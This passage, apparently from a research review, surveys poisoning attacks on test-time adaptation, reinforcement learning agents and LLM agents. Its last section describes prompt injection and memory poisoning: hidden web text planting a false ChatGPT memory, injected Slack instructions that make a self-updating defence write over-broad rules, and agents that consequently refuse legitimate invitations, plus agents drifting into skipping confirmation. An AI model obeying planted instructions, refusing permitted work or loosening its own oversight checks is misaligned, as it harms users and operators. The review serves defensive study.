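| PeTTA | 33.9% | 47.0% | 36.3% | 46.2% |
| ROID | 28.4% | 37.2% | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| EATA | 29.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| CoTTA | 31.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 43.8% |

The attack raised PeTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C by 13 points. The victim class makes up only a tenth of that average, so misclassifying every image in it would add at most 10 points, and the damage must have spread to other classes. But these averages don't show that the models collapsed in the formal sense. On CIFAR-10-C, all four attacked methods still did much better than the model that did not adapt. On CIFAR-100-C, all four did worse than that model, though CoTTA did so even without an attack. The effect was smaller on ImageNet-C, a harder set with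 1,000 classes, where error rose by at most about 7 points.

In Hoang and colleagues' tests on a simple baseline, stronger augmentation led to more damage. They write that the attack can only succeed where a method uses augmentation, but EATA does not train on augmented images, and its error on CIFAR-100-C still rose by 13 points. Turning augmentation off would probably reduce the damage, but the model would still be vulnerable.

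CoTTA's resistance may come from its teacher, which changes slowly and supplies the labels. In the baseline tests, the attack was less effective when the teacher supplied the labels instead of the student, and slower updates also weakened it, but neither stopped it completely. CoTTA is still not a safe choice in general, because its accuracy was close to chance on the earlier stream, where images of the same class arrived together without any attack.

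The attacker also has to keep submitting images and occupy the model's input stream for a long time, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge. Few users of a busy shared service could do that.

### Harming other people's images

Attackers with a smaller share of the input have to affect how the model processes other users' images. The quickest way is through batch normalisation, which rescales each internal signal using its mean and spread across the current batch. If 19 images in a batch of 20 produce a value of about 1 for some signal and the attacker's image produces 101, the mean rises from about 1 to about 6, which shifts the rescaled values of all the other images.

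Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used this to make a model assign a chosen wrong label to somebody else's unaltered image. They succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C when they controlled 5% of the batch. Their attacker knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In most of their experiments, they crafted the images to exploit the batch statistics and ignored the weight updates. If a model recalculates these statistics from scratch for each batch, that part of the damage disappears with the next batch, so the high success rate is not evidence of lasting harm.

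Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replace the mean with the median in *MedBN*. They prove that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. In the example above, the median stays at about 1. The defence improved robustness for all seven adaptation methods they tested, including against attacks that build up over several batches.

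However, the theorem covers only the centre of the values. Park and colleagues still calculate the spread by averaging squared distances from the median, because using a median for the spread as well made the model much less accurate. In the example, the attacker's image raises the spread to about 22, almost the same as with ordinary batch normalisation, which shrinks the differences between the honest images. The median is also unlikely to help much against resubmitted mistakes, which are ordinary photographs and may fill most of a batch. Nobody seems to have tested the median against that attack.

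### Attacks under realistic limits

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier attacks exaggerated the danger by assuming too powerful an attacker. Its attacker knows the model's original weights but not its current ones, cannot see other users' images, and must share the input stream with those users while the model adapts. The attacker trains a copy to match the changing model's answers and uses it to design poisoned images. One kind makes the model as unsure as possible between wrong classes, which causes large updates. Another makes it confidently wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the classes to evade safeguards that detect when one class dominates. Both kinds must also produce internal features like those of normal images.

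The results depended heavily on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, one attack raised the error on other users' images from 19.7% to 73.9% for TENT, which simply minimises entropy by adjusting the normalisation layers. Without adaptation, the error was 43.8%. The same attack raised CoTTA's error only from 16.5% to 17.5% and ROID's from 16.4% to 17.0%. No attack that Su and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10-C raised the error of either method by more than five points, though some attacks added nearly ten points on ImageNet-C.

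They then added defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. Skipping inputs the model was unsure about reduced the error under the first kind of poison from 73.9% to 35.9%, but the error under the second was still 46.2%, because the model makes confident predictions on those images. Adding augmentation reduced the two figures to 20.1% and 24.0%. Averaging the weights as well brought both to around 20%, about the same as TENT without an attack.

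Augmentation was one of the best defences against Su and colleagues' poison, although it made the resubmission attack worse. The poison depends on precise changes to pixels, which random rotation and recolouring can disrupt, but resubmitted images contain no such changes. An operator who drops augmentation to defend against resubmission may become more vulnerable to the poison.

Poison can also spread between devices that never see each other's data. In federated learning, each device updates its own copy of a model and a server combines the updates. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) adapts Su and colleagues' attack to this setting. Five of the ten devices were malicious and poisoned half the images in their batches. On the honest devices, TENT's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C. CoTTA did worse here than TENT. Its accuracy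 on CIFAR-100-C fell from 65.9% to 50.7%, below the 53.2% of a model that did not adapt. Iftee and colleagues attribute CoTTA's worse result to its updating more of the network.

The poison may not have caused all of that drop. When the devices shared nothing, so that the poison could not reach the honest ones, CoTTA's accuracy on the honest devices still fell from 66.2% to 61.7%. The malicious devices also kept taking part, so the results do not show what would happen after they left.

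### When clean images follow the attack

Cong, He and colleagues (2023) did test this in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*. Their attacker knows which adaptation method the model uses and has data similar to its training data, but cannot see the model's weights or answers. Given that limited access, it is odd that Hoang and colleagues class this attack as white-box and call their own the first black-box one, although theirs does require less background knowledge.

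The most dramatic results came from DUA, a method that updates only the running averages of a model's normalisation statistics. Ten images with added random noise reduced one model's accuracy on clear photographs from 76.2% to 41.8%.

Cong and colleagues tested recovery with a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs with severe glass blur. Without adaptation, the classifier scored 58.1% on these photographs. After 20 poisoned images followed by 100 clean ones with the same blur, DUA's accuracy reached 64.47%. This is better than the score without adaptation, though they present it as an incomplete recovery. When 500 clean images followed the poisoned ones, accuracy reached 66.6% after 50 poisoned images and 66.2% after 500, so the amount of poison made almost no difference. When the 500 clean images came before the 500 poisoned ones, accuracy was 44.4%.

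The attack changed DUA's running averages but not the weights that recognise objects. The damage fades because DUA's update rule replaces at least 0.5% of those averages with each new image. After 100 clean images, at most 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰) of the damaged averages remains, and after 500, at most 8%.

Cong and colleagues report broadly similar recovery for three other methods, including one that updates the whole feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Recovery in that method is stronger evidence, because damage to those weights does not automatically fade like an old entry in an average. They call recovery "inevitable" for their attacks and leave the study of irreversible damage to future work. However, they did not design the poison to last, and they measured accuracy rather than how well the model could adapt to a new kind of corruption.

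Hoang and colleagues, by contrast, state in both of their papers that a collapsed model cannot recover unless the operator resets all its parameters. They did not test this by following the resubmission attack with clean images. Their best evidence comes from an experiment without an attacker, in which RoTTA adapted to a long stream of continuously changing corruptions. Its error rate reached about 100% after about 40,000 steps and was still about 100% at 80,000, roughly 2.5 million images later. But the stream that caused the collapse never stopped, so the experiment does not show whether the model would have recovered on an easier stream.

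Theory gives good reason to expect collapse to persist. A class that the model never predicts no longer appears among the labels it trains on. If the model is also certain of its wrong answers, their entropy and the gradient are both zero, so nothing corrects the mistake. The models that Cong and colleagues attacked had lost accuracy but may not have reached this state, so their recovery does not contradict the theory.

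However, this argument applies only while the model learns from its own predictions. A correctly labelled image of a missing class would produce a large error and a strong signal to the output layer. Many of these methods also change only the normalisation layers, so most of the original weights remain unchanged. A collapsed model may therefore have kept its plasticity and lack only correct labels.

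## Do reinforcement learning agents recover once an attack stops?

Few experiments directly test whether agents recover once an attack stops. In the clearest one, an agent recovered after an attack on its rewards ended, but it stored what it learned in a table of numbers instead of a neural network. Experiments on agents that use neural networks usually continue the attack until training ends, so they don't show how much those agents would recover if they kept learning after the attack.

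### A harmed agent collects worse data

Unlike an image classifier, which receives the same images however badly it labels them, a reinforcement learning agent takes actions that determine what it observes next. An attack that changes the agent's behaviour therefore also changes its future data, and this effect can continue after the attack stops.

Suppose an agent chooses again and again between action A, which pays 1, and action B, which pays 0.5. It keeps an estimate of what each action pays and updates the estimate for whichever action it took:

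new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward received − old estimate)

An attacker makes A's reward appear to be −1 until the agent's estimate settles there, and then leaves. If the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will choose B forever and never find out that A's reward is 1 again. It can still learn, since trying A fourteen times would raise that estimate above 0.5. An agent that acts at random in 2% of its steps would try A in 1% of them, so it would recover after about 1,400 steps.

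Recovery therefore depends on exploration, which means taking actions that do not currently look best. Many agents explore less as training goes on, so a late attack may take longer to undo. Exploration also works less well in longer tasks. If an agent had to take ten seemingly worse actions in a row to get the better payoff, and took each with a probability of 1%, it would practically never get it.

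A replay buffer can also prolong the harm, because the agent keeps training on poisoned records after the attack stops. Suppose a buffer holds the latest 50,000 records and an attack has lasted long enough to poison all of them. After 25,000 clean steps, half the records are still poisoned. If the agent trains on 32 randomly chosen records at every step, it uses each record 32 times on average before overwriting it.

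The buffer also delays the start of the damage. *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019) describes attacks on an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. Under heavy attack, the clean records still in the buffer helped the agent at first, but the benefit disappeared after about 50,000 steps, when new experience had completely replaced them.

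An agent that still performs badly after an attack may be exploring too little, training on poisoned data left in its replay buffer, or using a network that can no longer learn well. An operator can remove the poisoned data by emptying the buffer. To check whether the network is the problem, an experimenter can train a newly initialised network on the agent's experience, as Nikishin and colleagues did with agents that had not been attacked.

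### When the jamming stopped

*How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) studied an attack that ended while the agent kept learning. The agent runs a mobile base station and assigns blocks of radio spectrum to users' requests. Each request is weighted by priority, and the agent earns that weight as a reward for serving the request.

The attacker has no access to the base station's software. It jams some of the blocks by transmitting on them, so the requests assigned to those blocks fail and earn nothing. Because its energy is limited, the attacker trains its own reinforcement learning agent to choose which blocks to jam. It learns whether an attack worked by listening for the short messages that users' devices send after a failed transmission.

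The base station uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for every combination of situation and action. After each action, it updates one entry:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation − old value)

Here α is the step size and γ is the discount factor. Jamming lowers the values of assignments that would normally work well. After the jamming stops, the base station keeps treating those blocks as unreliable until new rewards from them raise their values.

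Shi and colleagues define recovery time as the time from the end of the jamming until performance returns to its level before the attack. Performance took longer to recover, and the base station lost more reward, after jamming by the trained attacker than after random jamming or a short-sighted strategy that maximised immediate damage. The base station learned to work around the short-sighted strategy during the attack.

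The paper contradicts itself about whether the agent recovers. Its abstract states that "the performance does not recover even after the adversary stops jamming", but the main text states that the algorithm will recover by itself. A recovery time makes sense only if the agent recovers, so the abstract probably means that recovery is not immediate.

This result shows that a learner can unlearn the bad habits an attack has taught it. It provides no evidence about plasticity loss, because a table cannot lose plasticity. With a fixed step size, each update moves an entry the same fraction of the way towards its new target, regardless of earlier updates. The result also compares the agent with its own earlier performance, and an identical agent that was never attacked might have improved in the meantime.

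### Deep agents that recovered under attack

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the value of each action. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked DQN agents that were learning the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The attacker knew the network's current weights and intercepted the game's output before it reached the agent. It made tiny changes to the screen's pixels that pushed the network towards a wrong action, but it could not change the score.

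The attack began when the agents were already playing close to their best. The attacker altered each screen with a fixed probability. At 20% and 40%, the agents' scores fell and then climbed back towards their best level. At 80% and 100%, the agents did not recover before the experiment ended. If longer training would not have changed this outcome, the threshold for recovery in these games lies between 40% and 80%. The pole-balancing agent also recovered at 20% and 40% but not at 80% or 100%.

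But the attack never stopped during training. The agents that recovered had learned to play despite the altered screens, which is different from recovering after an attack ends. Behzadan and Munir then tested the trained agents on unaltered screens, without further training. Those attacked at 20% and 40% played almost as well as the original agent, but those attacked at 80% and 100% played much worse.

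The poor scores at the higher rates may not reflect lasting damage. An agent that has trained almost entirely on altered screens could do badly on normal ones because it is no longer used to them. More training on normal screens would show whether it could relearn the game, and how quickly compared with a new agent.

Behzadan and Munir suggest that scores start to rise once the replay buffer holds enough altered screens for the agent to learn to handle them. That does not explain why agents failed at higher attack rates, where the buffer fills with altered screens sooner. Perhaps the agents also needed to keep seeing normal screens.

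The way an agent explored affected its recovery. Agents that explored by adding noise to their network's weights had a larger drop in performance than agents that sometimes took random actions, but they started to recover after fewer training steps.

The survey *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) describes an experiment in which an agent also recovered while an attacker was altering its rewards. Before the agent, a DQN variant, trained on each batch of experiences, the attacker flipped the signs of the rewards that most influenced the loss. It could alter at most 5% of the experiences at each training step. The attack delayed learning, but the agent eventually found the best actions.

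### Penalties the agent learns to avoid

More efficient attacks on rewards exploit the fact that the agent's actions determine the data it learns from. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker who sees each situation, action and reward but knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment works. The attacker picks a random action for each situation in advance. One attack penalises the agent for taking that action or one close to it, and the other penalises it for taking any others.

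In a maze, for example, the first attack penalises a random direction at every point. At some junction, that direction will probably be the only way out. The agent learns not to take it and never reaches the exit. The second attack teaches the agent that moving at random is the best policy.

The attacker has to alter only a few rewards because the agent soon avoids the penalties. For tasks with a fixed list of actions, Xu and colleagues prove that, if the penalty is large enough,

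expected number of altered rewards ≤ ((1 − *p*) × δ + *p*) × *T*

*T* is the number of training steps. An efficient learner has a high chance of finding a nearly optimal policy while straying from the best actions in at most a share δ of its steps. The chance that it fails to do so is *p*. Both δ and *p* refer to the environment as the attacker has altered it. With δ = 5% and *p* = 1%, the attacker alters about 6% of the rewards.

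Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on six algorithms and eight standard control tasks, capping altered rewards at between 0.5% and 20% of training steps. In most cases, at least one attack made the agent's best policy considerably worse, while altering rewards at random times had little effect. Exceptions included a DQN variant that learned to land a simulated spacecraft despite both attacks. They chart the losses, averaged over ten runs, but do not give an overall figure.

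The same mechanism could make the damage outlast the attack. In a task where the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill, agents rarely took the penalised actions after the first few rounds of training. If the attacker had left at that point, the agents' experience would hardly have changed. They would have had to try those actions again to find out that the penalties were gone. This is an inference, and the main experiments do not include a separate phase without the attack to test it.

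Some of those runs may include an unplanned period without attack. Once the attacker had used up its allowance of altered rewards, the agent would have received unaltered rewards for the rest of training. Xu and colleagues scored each agent by its best policy from any point in the run, so an agent that recovered fully before the end would have scored well. The low scores would be evidence of lasting harm if the allowance ran out early, but the main results do not show when it ran out.

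*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Xu and Singh (2023), describes an attack that steers agents towards policies the attacker chooses. The attacker could presumably choose a policy that explores as little as possible, which would make recovery harder.

### Flipping rewards when the agent does well

A newer attack adapts to the agent's progress. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) simulated a radio network in which an agent aims a transmitter's signals and controls a panel of small reflectors on a building. The agent's reward is mainly the data rate users receive. It learns with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that uses a replay buffer and encourages varied actions.

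The attacker waits until the agent's recent performance exceeds a threshold, then either reverses the sign of the reward, so good actions look harmful, or shrinks it, so they look less valuable. With reversed rewards, the agent settled on a worse policy than it did with a defence in place. At one threshold, shrinking the rewards did more damage than reversing them. The results appear as charts averaged over ten runs, and the share of rewards altered is unclear because it depends on how often the agent did well.

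This attack pauses whenever the agent performs badly, so the agent receives true rewards during the pauses. If it uses them to improve, the attack resumes. An agent that is fully able to recover could therefore look permanently damaged for as long as the attacker kept monitoring it. Tashman and Cherkaoui did not switch the attack off and continue training, which would have shown whether the agent could recover.

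One defence limits each reward to a fixed range and discards it if it is too far from the average of recently accepted rewards. This kept extreme values out of the replay buffer and raised data rates under attack. However, the filter's first average comes from ten rewards that are assumed to be clean. An attacker who is present from the start could distort that average, and the filter might then reject genuine rewards after the attack ends.

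### Harm through irrelevant messages

An attacker can slow an agent's learning without altering its rewards or hiding anything from it. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, let the attacker do nothing except append a few numbers to each observation. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the agent saw the four numbers that describe the cart and pole, plus two from the attacker:

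observation = (true state, *f*(true state))

The function *f* stays the same throughout the agent's training, so the message contains no randomness and no information that the agent could not work out from the true state. Lu and colleagues compare the message to tags that someone adds to items in a recommender system, or to an interactive billboard in a self-driving car's view.

They prove that these messages cannot affect an agent that stores a separate table entry for each observation, provided its initial entries do not depend on the message. They also prove that a learner guaranteed to reach the best policy will still reach it, though the messages may slow it down. Any harm must therefore come from a neural network's use of the same weights for different situations.

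The attacker finds a harmful *f* by trial and error. It starts with a set of slightly different functions, trains an agent from scratch with each one, and measures the average reward over the whole training run. Then it shifts *f* towards the versions that led to the lowest rewards and repeats. For the pole-balancing task, this took more than eight million training runs, which four graphics processors completed in two hours. The attacker never sees the victim's weights or actions, but the agents it trains learn in the same way as the victim.

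The victims used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the agent's policy in limited steps and trains on recent experience without a long-term replay buffer. Lu and colleagues trained ten new victims with the finished *f* in each of four tasks, including a simplified version of Breakout. These victims learned much less successfully than agents that received random messages or only zeros.

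To find out why, they divided each pole-balancing agent's experience into ten groups, from the beginning of an attempt to its end, and compared the groups' gradients. With the harmful messages, updates from early moments interfered with updates from late ones, so learning to start well made the agent worse at finishing. With messages designed to help, the gradients pointed in similar directions.

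Lu and colleagues did not test whether the victims recovered after the harmful messages stopped. The damage they reported is a low average reward during training, which might only mean that the victims learned slowly. The agents that received zeros throughout would make a good unattacked comparison group. An experimenter could replace the harmful messages with zeros, continue training both groups, and measure the gap between them. Because PPO has no long-term buffer, old poisoned data could not explain a lasting gap.

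In another experiment, the attacker used messages during training to implant a backdoor, then sent new messages to the trained agent to control its actions. For example, the attacker made a robot arm reach for the attacker's target instead of its own. This shows that messages sent during training can have a lasting effect on the agent's weights, but it doesn't show that the agent lost its ability to learn.

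### Poisoning the agent's predictions

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and use it to plan. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attacked such agents during fine-tuning. Each world model was first trained on a million clean transitions, which are records of a situation, the action taken, the reward and what happened next. The agent's operator then fine-tuned it on 5,000 more transitions. The attacker could alter 10% of those, and changed only the record of what happened next.

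The attacker first searches for a harmful world model, one that makes the agent plan badly although its predictions stay close to the truth. It then picks the records that disagree most with that model and adjusts them to make ordinary fine-tuning move the victim towards it. In simplified form, it minimises

(1 − α) × (1 − cosine of the angle between two gradients) + α × penalty for conspicuous changes

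One gradient comes from training on the poisoned data, and the other would turn the clean model into the harmful one. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction. A higher α makes the poison harder to detect but usually weaker.

With settings that favoured stealth, the attack lowered the agents' average return (total reward per attempt) in all twelve main tasks. The loss ranged from 4% for a simulated running cheetah to 25% for a simulated running dog. In two tasks, random changes to the records lowered return more than the carefully designed ones did, and in one of these the loss was more than twice as large. In a separate test with another kind of world model, poisoning 15% of the data reduced the success rate in a pushing task from 92% to 77%.

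Hu and colleagues also varied the amount of poisoned and clean data for a simulated walking humanoid, using a somewhat less stealthy setting.

| Altered records | All records in the fine-tuning round | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 866 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 844 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 739 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 521 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 317 |
| 1,500 | 5,000 | 242 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 540 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 607 |
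| 500 | 25,000 | 679 |

With enough clean data added to make the dataset five times as large, the agent still regained less than half of the return it had lost to the 500 altered records. Returns varied widely between attempts, with a standard deviation of 332 in the basic case of 500 altered records out of 5,000, so small differences in the table mean little.

This still does not test recovery, because the clean records were mixed with the poisoned ones instead of following them. Hu and colleagues measured the agents' returns after both the attack and the learning had ended. They describe an operator who fine-tunes the model periodically, so the natural next experiment would be a further round of fine-tuning on clean data, but they do not report one.

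There is reason to expect at least partial recovery in that next round, because a world model can learn from every step the agent takes, even steps that earn no reward. Clean records would therefore correct its predictions about situations the agent still encounters. Wrong predictions about actions the agent now avoids, like the estimate for action A in the invented example, could last longer.

Some defences could make matters worse. Hu and colleagues tried TRIM, which drops the records with the largest prediction errors during training. In one comparison on the walking task, it reduced the attacked agent's return from 521 to 183. They suspect the poison caused TRIM to remove clean records. An operator who later used the poisoned model to filter new data in a similar way might also discard the clean records that would repair it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

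### Three questions for each experiment

The table shows which parts of a full recovery test each of the six main experiments included.

| Experiment | What the attacker altered | Did the attack stop? | Did the agent then train on clean data? | Did it catch up with an unattacked twin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Q-table | Rewards, by jamming | Yes | Yes | No twin, but measured time to return to its earlier level |
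| Behzadan and Munir, DQN | 20% to 100% of screens | Only for the final tests | No | Not tested, though mildly attacked agents nearly matched the original |
| Xu and colleagues, six deep algorithms | Up to 0.5% to 20% of rewards | Only if the allowance ran out | Only in that case | Not tested separately |
| Lu and colleagues, PPO | Messages added to every observation | No | No | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues, world models | 10% of records in the main tests | Yes, after one round | No | Not tested |
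| Tashman and Cherkaoui, soft actor-critic | Rewards above a threshold, share unclear | Only while the agent did badly | No separate clean phase | Not tested |

None of the deep agents went through all three steps. DQN agents under intermittent attack recovered even while the attack continued, which suggests that mild damage is often temporary. The best evidence on severe damage comes from outside security research. Nikishin and colleagues' heavily primed agent did not recover during their experiment, but it was damaged by too much training on a little genuine experience, not by poisoning.

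## Can language model agents be disabled through what they learn?

Language model agents can be disabled through what they learn, at least for some kinds of work. Researchers have made agents refuse legitimate requests, or get most answers wrong, by influencing what the agents save in memory. In several tests the effect outlasted the attack. The attacks did not change the models' weights, so deleting the bad entry should restore the lost function, if someone can find it. A few harmful changes to the weights can do much broader damage, but the clearest demonstrations used special tools for editing or deleting knowledge rather than ordinary learning from use.

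Saved notes, skills and rules affect an agent because its software adds them to later prompts. One saved sentence can change everything the agent does while leaving its underlying abilities intact.

A 2024 demonstration disabled ChatGPT through its memory feature. *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how hidden text in a website or document made ChatGPT save a false memory that the user likes every question answered with a maintenance notice. ChatGPT then refused every request, including in new conversations. The user could recover by deleting the memory or switching the memory feature off, but had to realise that a memory was the cause.

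### A defence that writes its own rules

Some agents save rules specifically to protect themselves. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SED that learns from successful attacks. After each task, a judge (a separate call to a language model) reads the full record of the agent's actions. If the judge finds harm, a second component writes one or more rules, each stating when it applies, what to look for and how to respond. A third component files the rules in a tree, with broad rules above specific ones. Before the next task, SED selects up to three rules that resemble the request and adds them, along with the broader rules above them, to the agent's standing instructions.

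SED works well as a defence. Le and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Attacks on agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 49.0% of the time without a defence and 0.42% with SED. The agents completed 89.69% of ordinary tasks both with and without SED.

The rules have to generalise beyond past attacks to stop new ones, and an attacker can exploit this. SED also saves nothing from tasks that the judge considers harmless or that the agent refused, so if a bad rule makes the agent refuse an honest request, SED has no record of the mistake to learn from. This resembles the reinforcement learning agent that never retries an action after an attacker has made it look bad.

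### One attack, one overly broad rule

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, by Aymen Noor and Honglu Jiang, shows how an attacker can exploit this. The protected agent, working in a simulated Slack workspace, reads text containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and obeys it. The judge correctly identifies the harm. SED should then write a rule to ignore membership changes that come from untrusted text, but it often writes one that treats all membership changes as dangerous. The agent then refuses when its real user asks it to invite a colleague.

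The main experiment used Nemotron, an open-weight model, as the agent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for SED's components. Noor and Jiang compared a poisoned version of SED with a clean one that had learned from an ordinary injection but not from the membership attack. They ran the experiment ten times, with five legitimate invitation or membership tasks in each run. With the clean version, the agent completed all 50 tasks. After a single poisoned episode, it completed only 18 (36%) and refused at least one request in every run.

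The damage was narrow, and the agent still completed every unrelated task. SED blocked the original injection in all 60 attempts, so an operator who checked only security would have seen no problem. The effect varied between batches of runs, with a second set of ten repetitions giving 52% instead of 36%.

Further poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule. When the agent went back to harmless work, its success on the affected tasks rose to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory and the agent still had trouble with requests to add several people at once. The clean version had completed every task, which suggests residual damage of 35 to 40 percentage points.

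The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, because otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each obeyed in seven of eight Slack tests. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never obeyed in eight Slack and eight banking tests, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted all 16 attempts in a separate banking test. The poisoning therefore mainly threatens the agents that most need a defence. However, the hidden instructions were not tailored to each model, so an attacker who tried many versions might succeed more often.

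The successful attack on SED did not corrupt any component, and more direct attacks failed. Noor and Jiang tried to get their own instructions copied into a rule, to bury a useful rule under others, and to trick the filing component into writing an unsafe one. They also planted false reports of harm, which did not fool the judge in any of ten tests, and split a harmful act into innocent-looking steps, which the judge recognised in all three tests.

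SED's judge sometimes classified legitimate actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. Such mistakes can lead to unnecessary rules even without an attacker. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

### Teaching the defence what to allow

One remedy is to show the rule writer a harmless example alongside the attack. Noor and Jiang took this idea from *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose defence stores each condition for blocking a request together with a similar case that it should allow.

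Noor and Jiang's own remedy tests each new rule before SED saves it. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the same general kind as the attack. If the rule would block them, or has no exception for requests from the real user, the rule writer has up to two chances to narrow it. The table shows how many legitimate tasks the agents completed with each remedy. The gpt-oss figures cover only the two tasks that model completed reliably without poison.

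| Version of SED | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned | 52% | 44% |
| Poisoned, with a harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Poisoned, with the test for broad rules | 88% | 60% |

Both remedies helped without letting the original injection through, but neither restored full function, partly because the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the rule contained the right exception. Better rules alone would not fix those refusals.

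Choi and colleagues also tested poisoning attacks on their own defence. When the attacker could influence only the feedback the defence learned from, poisoning a fifth of the entries raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised them to 32.1%. The rate returned to 10.8% when the defence gave unchecked entries a tenth of the normal weight in its search for relevant ones.

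Learning from genuine attacks also made the defence refuse more. False refusals rose in 11 of the 12 tests in which it learned from a stream of new attacks, in one case from 5.1% to 17.0%. Some of that increase was a reasonable trade-off for blocking more attacks. Still, an attacker trying to make a self-updating defence less useful would be adding to a rise in false refusals that tends to happen anyway.

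### Correct experiences that teach the wrong lesson

Agents that learn how to solve problems can also generalise too far. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that review their past work and write general rules from it. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits unusual problems with correct solutions, plus warnings of disaster if the agent solves them any other way. To give an invented example, a shipping problem might require rounding up at every step because half-empty crates cannot travel. An agent that concludes it must always round up will then get ordinary sums wrong.

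An OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4 answered 98.86% of school maths problems correctly with its normal memory and 28.57% after the attack. On medical questions, its accuracy fell from 93.14% to 69.43%. The same agent scored 96.00% on the maths problems with no memory, so the model could still do the maths, and the memory left by the attack caused most of the errors.

In tests where the attack aimed to make an agent call tools unnecessarily, it still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 harmless queries, the longest test that Wang and colleagues reported. The attack had little effect when the attacker's examples made up only a small share of the experiences that the agent reviewed together, which again makes a personal agent more exposed than a shared one.

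*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that caused even larger drops in accuracy in agents that turn successful work into reusable skills. The attacker selects 15 genuine successes and attaches notes crediting each one to a habit that helps in those cases but not in general. In one system, this reduced accuracy from 92% to 13% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 78.57% to 3.81% on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy fell less on a set of programming problems, from 53.57% to 35.95%.

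Random guessing would score about 50% on both sentence tests. An agent that scores 3.81% can still answer, but it is applying a wrong rule very consistently, which is a better sign for repair than random answers would be.

The attacker in these experiments needs unusual access, because few outsiders can choose which experiences an agent learns from and annotate them. In a second system, the full attack reduced accuracy on the first sentence test from 94% to 24%, but accuracy was 96% without the annotations. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the *OEP* attack on both systems. It lowered accuracy on that test by only 4 points in one and 15 in the other, so an attack that causes large losses in one agent may not do so in another. Their main experiments measure performance once the skill exists and do not test whether later experience corrects it.

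### Drift through ordinary conversation

Memory can also change for the worse without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday conversations of 24 turns with OpenClaw agents and examined what the agents saved. Many of the saved changes loosened the requirement to ask for confirmation or gave the agent more freedom to act. In some models, ordinary chat produced nearly as many of these changes as conversations with a planted instruction. The agents did not lose function and, if anything, became too willing to act, but a temporary request had again become a lasting rule.

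The proposed defence, StateGuard, checks each change to the agent's long-term files and reverses those that look dangerous. It removed almost all the measured drift, but its false-positive rate was 48% to 61%, depending on the model and settings. If StateGuard ran automatically, the agent would lose about half of the harmless things it tried to remember and would learn much more slowly, even though its weights were undamaged. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead.

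### Finding and deleting a bad memory

An operator can repair a poisoned memory by deleting everything in it, but this can also remove the agent's protection against the original attack. Without any saved rules, the Nemotron agent completed all five legitimate Slack tasks, but it also obeyed the hidden instruction in all six versions of the attack that Noor and Jiang tried. To bring back the invitations without the vulnerability, the operator needs to remove one rule and keep the rest.

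Agents do not reliably remove malicious memories themselves. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 test cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. Malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. The experimenters then gave each poisoned agent a general clean-up request that did not identify the malicious entry. In 56.1% of the poisoned cases, the agent removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept all the useful memories it was supposed to keep. Success rates differed by up to 41.3 percentage points between memory systems in otherwise matched tests.

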